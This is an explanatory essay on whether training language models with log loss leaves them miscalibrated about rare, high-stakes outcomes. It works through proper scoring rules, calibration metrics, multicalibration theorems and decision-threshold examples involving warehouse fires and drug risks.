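# Does training on log loss leave language models miscalibrated about rare, high-stakes outcomes?

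## Log loss, calibration and the cost of being wrong

In the first stage of their training, language models learn to reduce log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to whatever actually came next, averaged over many cases. A forecaster scored this way gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians and meteorologists worked out scoring rules with this property in the 1950s, partly to keep weather forecasters honest. Since language models train on one of these rules, one might expect their probabilities to be well calibrated.

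That expectation is harder to rely on when an outcome is rare and misjudging it has serious consequences. Suppose a model estimates the yearly chance of a warehouse fire at 1 in 1,000,000 when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Both numbers are close to zero, but an owner who relies on the model's estimate may skip an inspection that was worth paying for.

### Next-token training

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt oss* models lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training set of trillions of them. At each position in a text, such a model turns everything so far into 201,088 probabilities that add up to 1. The training program looks up the probability of the token that really followed, computes the penalty, and nudges the model's internal weights so that the penalty would have been a little smaller. Over a text of N tokens, the log loss is

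$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position t.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Here each word is one token, and the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like". The three penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and the log loss is their average, 2.30. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 instead, the average would drop to 1.54. The penalty is zero when the model gives a probability of 1 to what happens, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole gpt oss vocabulary would have a log loss of 12.2.

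Developers also use log loss to compare models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure for the industry and published OpenAI's results for 13 base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used those results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Models are therefore quickly getting better at next-token prediction, but these figures are averages over ordinary code and are little evidence of how well models predict any particular rare event.

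### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Write $S(P,y)$ for the penalty when the forecast was P and the outcome was y, and $S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In words, the true probabilities always achieve the best expected score, and under a strictly proper rule nothing else does as well. (Some authors, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward and reverse the inequality.)

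The idea came out of weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier as the first to look for a score that a forecaster could not game by being dishonest. In 1950 he proposed the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, now called the Brier score. I. J. Good's work on the logarithmic score followed in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general principle in 1956.

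A small calculation shows the principle at work. Say the true chance of rain is 30%. A forecaster who reports a probability q has an expected log loss of

$$-0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q).$$

At q = 0.3, the expected log loss is 0.611. Reporting 10% raises it to 0.765 and reporting 50% raises it to 0.693, and setting the derivative to zero confirms that 0.3 is the minimum. Suppose the penalty were instead the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The honest forecast of 30% would then have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 0% would have only 0.30. Unlike log loss, this rule is improper, and a forecaster trained on it would learn to report zero for anything less likely than not.

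The inequality compares a forecast with the best of all possible forecasts, but training a real network searches only a restricted family of them, with finite data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best member of a restricted family can be badly calibrated. A second limit is that next-token training scores a model on which words come next, so events in the world affect the score only through what people wrote about them.

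### Calibration and how to measure it

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, because a single forecast of 10% is compatible with either outcome.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and they want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

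Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins by probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. When the forecasts are a model's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula:

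$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, conf is the average confidence in the bin and acc is the share of answers in the bin that were right. For example, a model might give 900 answers with 95% confidence and get 94% of them right, and give 100 answers with 80% confidence and get 60% of them right. The error is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.029. For forecasts of events, acc is the share of events that occurred.

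The measure depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, and a forecaster can bring it close to zero by predicting the overall average rate every time. The Brier score and log loss do not reward that strategy, because they also penalise forecasts that fail to tell one case from another.

### Base models and post-training

A model trained only to predict the next token is a base model. Given a question, it continues the text, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with more questions. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on MAI-Thinking-1, credits the early stages of training with "broad predictive competence and knowledge". Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, preferences or checked answers. Nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot is using a post-trained model.

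Post-training changes what a model's probabilities represent, and *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes between its stages. Fine-tuning still uses log loss, but on example conversations, so the model learns to estimate how a helpful response would read. Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward for each complete output. Without any other term in the objective, the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

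Their example is a biased coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Anyone who wants to guess right as often as possible should guess heads on every toss. A model trained to guess correctly would thus put a probability near 100% on the word "heads", which far overstates the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from earlier studies that post-training tends to damage calibration, but current data on leading models are scarce. They found no calibration results in the public reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six other model releases.

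### Three things people call "the model's probability"

In the warehouse example, someone asks a model how likely a fire is this year, and it answers 1 in 10,000. This is a probability of an event in the world, and we could check such numbers against fire records from many similar warehouses.

Someone else asks which of the stored chemicals has the lowest flash point, and the model names one. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct, and each answer can be checked in a reference book.

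A third person asks for help burning the warehouse down. The model nearly always refuses, but it may produce usable instructions on a small fraction of attempts. That fraction is a fact about the model's behaviour rather than a forecast, and the model need not have any estimate of it.

There are two main ways to get the probability of an event from a language model. One is to give the model the start of a sentence about the event and compare the token probabilities of the possible endings. Wagner and Abend argue against this because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. They cite a finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The same event can also be worded in many ways, which splits its probability among the wordings. They recommend the second way, which is to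 have the model write out the probability, called its stated confidence.

Their case is theoretical, and there is a separate theoretical gap for stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, points out that the theory of proper scoring rules covers forecasters who output a number, while a language model outputs a string of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%". Next-token training scores that string as text, so it rewards a model for predicting how often writers put "80%" in such a place, whether or not those writers were right 80% of the time. The guarantee for log loss therefore does not automatically apply to either reading.

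Confidence in an answer can come from the same two sources, or from repeated sampling. The token-based method multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually with a correction for length. The sampling method asks the model the same question many times and measures the share of samples that give the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reviews all three methods and warns that consistency across samples does not guarantee correctness. A model can repeat the same mistake every time. Token probabilities also often make unreliable confidence scores, which *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) attributes to the fact that next-token training does not require a model to judge whether a finished answer is right.

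A model's stated confidence and its token probability can disagree sharply about the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested 20 combinations of five open post-trained models and four question-answering datasets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. Token probabilities looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 combinations, changing the text reversed which of the two measures had the lower expected calibration error. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing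 which measure the evaluator used and after what prompt.

Measuring the chance of a harmful output takes repeated runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, taking first one answer to each request and then 10,000 random samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on the single try and 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge labelled about three million outputs per model, so even a low false-positive rate would raise the 10,000-sample figures. Still, a single harmless answer is weak evidence that the chance of a harmful one is negligible.

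Simply running a model many times becomes impractical as outcomes get rarer. If the true chance of an outcome is 1 in 50,000, then 10,000 runs will turn up nothing about 82% of the time. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful outputs are common. They then weight each output by how much less, or more, likely the original model was to produce it. This lets them estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

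Small chances matter here because of volume. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. If n queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of at least one bad output is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, a million queries produce one bad output on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

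How accurately a model forecasts rare events and how often it produces harmful output are different questions, and evidence about one need not apply to the other. A model could forecast fires very accurately and still write arson instructions once in 10,000 attempts, and a model that always refuses to write them could still be wrong about the probability of a fire by a factor of a hundred.

### The decision threshold

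The value of a probability estimate depends on how someone uses it. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Taking the precaution is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than the decision threshold, C/L.

Suppose a $1,000 inspection would prevent a $50 million fire. The inspection is worth paying for whenever the probability of the fire exceeds 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two amounts.

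Suppose an inspection costs an owner 1 and prevents a loss of 50,000, so it is worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 1 in 50,000. An error in the model's estimate affects the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of this threshold. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the model gives 1 in 100, the owner inspects either way. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the model gives 1 in 1,000,000, the owner skips the inspection, which saves 1 but leaves an expected loss of 5. If those two numbers are swapped, the owner spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.05. Overestimating the risk can therefore waste at most the price of the inspection, while underestimating it can cost many times that.

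Log loss doesn't depend on C, the cost of a precaution, or L, the loss it would prevent. If a model gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and it happens, the penalty is 13.8, whether the event is a warehouse fire or a misprint. Accuracy about high-stakes outcomes therefore has to come from getting probabilities right in general, or from something other than log loss. It remains to ask whether training gets a probability like 1 in 50,000 right and, where it doesn't, whether the model's estimate is too low, so that people go without precautions they need, or too high, so that they pay for precautions they don't need.

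## What the theorems guarantee

The proof that true probabilities minimise expected log loss takes only a few lines. Suppose outcome i really occurs with probability $p_i$, which is above zero, and a model gives it probability $q_i$. The model's expected log loss is $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. Subtracting the expected log loss of the true probabilities leaves $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. Since $\ln x \le x-1$ for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1,

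$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = -\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \ge -\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right) = 1-\sum_i q_i = 0.$$

Log loss is therefore strictly proper. The quantity on the left is the excess loss, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0.154 for the forecaster who reports a 10% chance of rain when the true chance is 30%.

The same reasoning covers whole documents, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses the exact relation that lowering a model's average log loss per token by δ lowers its excess loss on documents of n tokens by nδ.

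Applying the proof to a trained model requires three further assumptions. One is unlimited data, because the proof concerns the expected loss, while training lowers the loss on a sample. If an event has a 1 in 50,000 chance of occurring in each record, a sample of 20,000 records contains no case of it about 67% of the time, and a forecast of zero then has the lowest loss on those records.

Another assumption is that some setting of the model's weights produces the true probabilities. Cao and Vempala give a counterexample. The text "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" has one correct continuation, but if factoring is hard, as is usually assumed, a next-token model of limited size must fail at such prompts once the numbers are large enough. The last assumption is that training finds the best setting, but in practice developers stop when the loss is low enough or the budget runs out.

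### When the model cannot represent the truth

Without these assumptions, logistic regression can be badly calibrated, and Błasiok and colleagues construct a case in which it is. Some people expect calibration anyway. Błasiok and colleagues quote the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, which states that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly.

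A fair coin toss determines y, which is 0 on tails and 1 on heads. A number x is then drawn uniformly from between −3 and 1 if y = 0, or from between −1 and 3 if y = 1. The task is to predict y from x. The true probability that y = 1 rises in steps, from 0% when x is below −1, to 50% when x is between −1 and 1, to 100% when x is above 1.

Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(ax+b)})$, and training sets a and b. Log loss is lowest at b = 0 and a ≈ 1.45, where it is 0.424, compared with 0.347 for the true probabilities. The resulting forecasts are miscalibrated: y = 1 in half of the cases given a 25% or 75% chance, in every case given 90%, and in no case given 10%.

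Unlimited data and perfect optimisation don't help here, even though this kind of model can be calibrated. Setting a and b to zero gives every case a probability of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated because y = 1 in half of all cases. But that forecast has a log loss of 0.693, and other values of a and b give a lower loss, so minimising log loss doesn't select zeros.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

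We can repair the S-curve's forecasts without looking at x again. If we replace every forecast between 19% and 81% with 50%, every lower one with 0% and every higher one with 100%, the log loss drops to 0.347. Błasiok and colleagues call such a rule, which takes only the old forecast and returns a new one, post-processing.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens with frequency v among the cases given probability v, and propriety makes v the best single number to report for them. If it is miscalibrated, replacing v with the observed frequency wherever the two differ lowers the loss. A model can therefore be calibrated even when its loss is far above the minimum, as long as reducing the loss requires more information than the forecast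 itself contains.

Real networks are at best approximately calibrated, so the paper also gives a version with error bounds. Write f(x) for the forecast and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. For squared loss, the post-processing gap is

$$\text{pGap}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,(y-f(x))^2-\inf_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(y-\kappa(f(x))\bigr)^2,$$

where κ ranges over gentle adjustments: the amount it adds to a forecast may not change faster than the forecast does. The smooth calibration error is

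$$\text{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where η gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1 and obeys the same speed limit. If events happen more often than forecast in some range, a weighting that favours that range exposes the error. Unlike expected calibration error, the measure needs no bins and does not jump when forecasts move slightly. The two quantities bound each other:

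$$\text{smCE}(f)^2\le \text{pGap}(f)\le 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

For log loss, the adjustments change the log odds, ln(v/(1−v)), by at most 4, which multiplies or divides the odds by up to 55. If such an adjustment can reduce log loss by at most G, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{G/2}$. For example, if no such adjustment can lower a model's log loss by more than 0.0008, the model's smooth calibration error is at most 0.02.

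An error of 0.02 is small for a forecast of 40% but is 200 times as large as a forecast of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a model gives every warehouse a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of fire when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Its smooth calibration error is 0.000099, and correcting the mistake would lower the log loss by less than 0.0004, so the model easily passes the test above.

Approximate calibration is also a weaker guarantee for decisions than perfect calibration. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a user with no other information can do no better than to take them at face value. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show that this can fail completely when calibration is only approximate. Suppose an event always happens in half of cases and never happens in the other half, and a model forecasts 49% for the first half and 51% for the second.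 The model's smooth calibration error is no more than 0.01, yet someone who acts whenever the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong every time and would be right every time by doing the opposite.

Adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them restores a guarantee. If losses are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and the noise reaches up to σ in either direction, the user's loss exceeds that of the best reinterpretation of the noisy forecasts by at most an amount of order σ + smCE/σ, where smCE is the smooth calibration error. This bound is tightest when σ is about the square root of smCE. For an smCE of 0.0001, the noise would be about 0.01, which is 500 times the warehouse owner's decision threshold of 1 in 50,000. The guarantee is therefore useful for decisions near even odds, but it provides almost no assurance for decisions about small risks.

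### Why large networks plausibly qualify

Logistic regression fails the test because it cannot turn its S-shaped curve into a step function. A deep network can, because a few extra layers are enough to represent a gentle adjustment of its outputs. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, continued training would probably find it, or the developers would add layers and train again. They prove a simplified version of this claim. If training minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity, and any gentle adjustment adds at most 1 to that measure, then the post-processing gap is at most λ.

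The argument holds only if the loss on new data is near its minimum. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss revealed little about their loss on new images, and many were poorly calibrated. Large language models typically see most of their data only once, so their training loss is a good guide to their loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues describe the link to real networks as heuristic, and they have no proof that ordinary training on natural data produces a calibrated model.

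Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to base models and to the calibration of whole answers as well as tokens. They assume that pretraining leaves no "easy wins" behind. According to a footnote, this assumption must hold separately for each set of questions used to measure calibration, which is important for rare outcomes. They find it plausible when the set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. Trivia questions probably meet that condition. Questions about an unusual industrial accident may not, so a model could be well calibrated on its training text as a whole and still have easy wins left on those questions.

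Cao and Vempala prove a result about next-token training without this assumption, for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Their result concerns tests that read a passage of k tokens and the text before it, then return yes or no. If a test returns yes at rates that differ by α between real text and the model's text, reweighting the model's outputs lowers its log loss by at least α²/4k per token. Their procedure minimises the loss at one network size, then at a slightly larger one, and stops when the larger network's loss is not much lower. With probability at least 0.9, trying two sizes is enough, and the two rates then differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε for every test of limited complexity.

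This is a strong result for grammar or arithmetic, but ε is again an absolute difference. If 1 in 10,000 passages describes a certain kind of accident and the model never produces one, a test for such passages has an advantage of only 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow that omission. The theorem's network size grows as 1/ε⁴, so tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the network 100 million times larger. A smaller network might do as well in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The theorem also covers only agreement with the training text.

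### A calibrated forecast can still be badly wrong

Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients face a 1 in 100 risk from a drug and the rest face none. The average risk is 1 in 10,000. A model that predicts a risk of 1 in 10,000 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it understates the risk a hundredfold for the patients who face it.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so the decision threshold is a risk of 1 in 1,000. Among a million patients, 10,000 are at risk, and about 100 of them will be harmed. A hospital that relies on the model's forecast gives nobody the precaution and loses 100,000. If it knew who was at risk, it would spend 10,000 on precautions for them and lose nothing further. Giving everyone the precaution would cost 1,000,000. Post-processing the forecasts doesn't help, because every patient has the same one.

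A calibrated forecast is in general an average of the true probabilities of the cases that receive it. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against confusing this average with the true probability of an individual case. It uses the term "grouping loss" for the part of the loss that comes from lumping together cases with different true probabilities. The paper includes a classifier that is calibrated and makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions at its threshold, yet gives every case a probability different from the true one. Log loss penalises grouping, but only slightly when the group at risk is small and harm is rare.

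### Calibration within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in lending. If a bank gave every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, its forecasts would be calibrated for that community but unfair to the members most likely to repay. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, but each must be big enough, and a computation of limited complexity must be able to identify its members from the available data.

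For a language model, the groups might be topics. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of predicting whether an answer is a hallucination. If medicine is one of the groups, the predictions are right on average across medical questions. This is a stronger guarantee than being right on average across all questions, but errors on common ailments and rare poisonings can still cancel out unless each is also a group.

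In the patient example, multicalibration would expose the error if the high-risk patients formed one of the groups and the data identified them. The usual formal condition is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\bigr]\bigr|\le\gamma$$

for every function c in the collection. In the simplest case, c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. For the high-risk patients, the left side is 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.0001), or 0.000099. The expectation runs over all patients, so the error shrinks with the size of the group, and any tolerance γ above 0.0001 lets the hundredfold mistake through.

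Guaranteeing a small calibration error across groups can take a very large number of examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent result that, for a finite collection of groups, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that substantially fewer are not enough in the worst case. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is a trillion. The hard part is protecting groups that nobody has thought to check. Checking one group that someone has already identified takes far fewer examples. A million patient records would include about 10,000 high-risk patients and 100 harms, which is plenty to show that a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 is wrong for that group.

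Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that minimising a loss can produce multicalibration on its own. Suppose a network with k nodes can pick out a group on which a larger predictor is off by β, in the sense of the formula above. Adding a small correction for that group lowers the squared loss by at least β² and requires only k + 2 more nodes. The best achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can't keep falling by large steps. At most network sizes, then, the extra nodes would lower the loss only slightly, so a network with nearly the lowest loss for its size must already be close to multicalibrated.

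More exactly, for all but at most (k + 2)/α choices of network size, every predictor within ε of the best loss for its size is multicalibrated with tolerance $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. The result extends to log loss under some technical conditions. For the hospital, a tolerance below 0.0001 would require α + ε to be under 0.00000001. Even if 1,000 nodes were enough to recognise the high-risk patients, the theorem would allow about 100 billion exceptions. Training would also have to come within a hundred-millionth of the best loss for the network's size. Błasiok and colleagues caution against concluding that multicalibration comes "for free", since the theorem assumes near-optimal training with unbounded data and its guarantee weakens for smaller groups.

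Experimental results are mixed. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) trained models on nine datasets, defined 10 to 20 groups in each, and compared ordinary training with methods that explicitly correct errors within groups. On most of the tabular datasets, which included income and credit records, simple neural networks gained little or nothing from the corrections. On one health dataset, such a network had a smoothed expected calibration error of 0.024 overall and 0.086 in its worst group, and the corrections did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

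For text and images, the method from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six comparisons. The error fell from 0.06 to 0.043 for a small language model that flagged toxic comments, and from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classified tissue images. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores the groups, did better on the toxic comments, lowering the error to 0.032. The largest language models in the study had only 90 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to current ones. The remaining errors are also large compared with rare risks. The 0.02 left in the tissue-image model is about twice the 0.0099 error in the forecast for the high-risk group in the patient example.

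## Why an average loss says little about rare outcomes

The calibration theorems limit only the absolute size of an error, so they allow estimates of small risks to be wrong by a large factor. Log loss is more sensitive because it depends on the ratio between the forecast and the true probability. But its penalty for a given wrong ratio shrinks as the event becomes less likely, and training averages that penalty over a large amount of text about other things.

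### The excess loss for a small probability

If an event has true probability p and a model forecasts q, the excess loss is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

When both probabilities are small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the second term is close to q − p. Writing r for the ratio q/p, the excess loss is about

$$p\,(r-1-\ln r).$$

Suppose the true chance of a warehouse fire is 1 in 10,000. The bracketed term is 1.40 for a tenfold underestimate and 6.70 for a tenfold overestimate, so the excess losses are 0.00014 and 0.00067 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The excess Brier score is (q − p)². The table also shows what each forecast costs the owner, who weighs a $1,000 inspection against a $50 million fire and so has a decision threshold of 1 in 50,000.

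| Forecast (true chance 1 in 10,000) | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Expected extra cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.00000001 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0000000081 | $4,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00000004 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.00000081 | $0 |

The two lowest forecasts fall below the threshold, so the owner saves $1,000 but faces an expected loss of $5,000. The overestimates don't change the decision, but log loss penalises the harmless overestimate almost five times as heavily as the costly underestimate. An underestimate has to be off by a factor of about 2,200 before its excess loss matches that of a tenfold overestimate.

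Log loss looks better when we have to choose which of two numbers to report and either could be true. Reporting 1 in 100,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 has an excess loss of 0.00014, and the opposite mistake has an excess loss of 0.00007. Log loss therefore penalizes the underestimate twice as much as the overestimate. For the owner, the underestimate is eight times as bad, because a needless inspection wastes only $500 on average.

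### Log loss and the Brier score near zero

Log loss is still much better suited to small probabilities than the Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the table, zero likewise gets a better Brier score than 3 in 10,000, even though a forecast of zero means that a fire is impossible. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that people compare small probabilities by their ratio, while the score uses their difference. It also argues that forecasters should not use the Brier score for calibration because it rewards forecasts at or near zero too much.

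Log loss's protection against a forecast of zero depends on leaving the penalty uncapped. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that log loss is no longer proper if any probability below 0.001 is treated as 0.001. For the warehouse, an honest forecast of 1 in 10,000 would then have an expected penalty of 0.00079, compared with 0.00069 for a forecast of zero, so a forecaster trained with this cap would learn to report zero.

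Even without a cap on the penalty, log loss only weakly corrects forecasts that are too low for a rare outcome. Networks usually output a score that works like log odds, and the slope of the expected log loss with respect to the log odds is q − p, the forecast minus the true probability. If the true probability of a fire is 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 gives a slope of 0.0009. If the forecast is too low, the slope cannot exceed 0.0001 in size, even at a forecast of one in a billion. The penalty is very large when a fire occurs that the model gave almost no chance, but fires are so rare that the average correction stays small.

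### How small the signal is

If a situation like this comes up once per million tokens, a tenfold underestimate adds about 0.14 billionths of a nat to the average log loss. The log loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year, a billion times as much. Nobody could detect the mistake from the average, but it costs the owner an expected $4,000 each time someone relies on the estimate.

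Training may still correct the mistake. A trillion tokens would contain a million such situations and about 100 fires, and the underestimate would add 140 nats to the total loss. That is overwhelming evidence against the underestimate, provided the model can recognise that these situations belong together. A model with capacity to spare could well learn the right probability. If capacity is short, this correction has to compete with other improvements. Improving the prediction of one token in a hundred by 0.001 nats would lower the average loss about 70,000 times as much as correcting the underestimate.

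For situations that come up less often, the data contain too few cases to distinguish such small probabilities. At 0.00014 nats per case, it takes about 7,000 relevant cases to gain one nat of evidence for 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100,000. One nat means the data are only 2.7 times as probable under the right number as under the wrong one. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 21,000 cases on average.

These figures are averages, and about half the time 7,000 cases include no fires. A record without fires fits the lower, wrong number better. No loss function removes this shortage of fires. Multiplying the loss on fires by 1,000 increases the influence of the recorded fires, but it can't add information about fires that nobody recorded.

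### What expected calibration error registers

Expected calibration error is even less sensitive to errors about rare outcomes. If a model gives every warehouse a 1 in 100,000 chance of fire and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the error is 0.00009. If warehouses make up 1% of the test, they contribute 0.0000009 to the overall figure.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on the scale of the probabilities among the measure's faults. Another is that, with more than two possible outcomes, the standard version checks only the probability of the most probable one. Suppose a model forecasts whether a warehouse will have no damage, minor damage or total destruction. If the model always rates "no damage" most probable, the standard version does not check the probability it gives to total destruction.

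Binning can also hide errors completely. Suppose half of the warehouses have a 1 in 1,000 risk and the other half a 1 in 100,000 risk, and a model's forecasts swap the two risks. All the forecasts fall in the lowest bin, from 0 to 10%, where the average forecast equals the observed frequency, so the expected calibration error is zero. But owners who rely on the forecasts will skip inspections that the dangerous warehouses need and pay for inspections of the safe ones that aren't worth the price.

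Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is an alternative. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for risk-averse uses because an average can hide large errors. It doesn't help here, because a gap of 0.00009 is tiny even as a maximum, and the maximum is also zero in the example with the two groups reversed. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a training loss for classifiers, leaves it out because sparsely filled bins and rare events can make it unstable.

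### Missing mass

Some outcomes never appear in the training data. The total probability that the next case will be one of them is called the missing mass.

Suppose an insurer has reports on 20 warehouse fires. Faulty wiring caused 8, cigarettes caused 5 and forklift batteries caused 3. Lightning, fireworks, a welding torch and a space heater caused one each. If the insurer used the raw frequencies as forecasts, it would give a new cause a probability of zero. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability is the share of fires whose cause appears only once in the reports, which is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

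If we remove one of the 20 reports at random, the chance that its cause is missing from the other 19 is exactly 4 in 20, because four of the reports have a cause that occurred only once. The next fire is in nearly the same position, except that we compare it with 20 reports instead of 19, so the chance that its cause is new should be about the same. Alan Turing came up with this way of estimating the chance, and I. J. Good, who also worked on the logarithmic score, published it in 1953.

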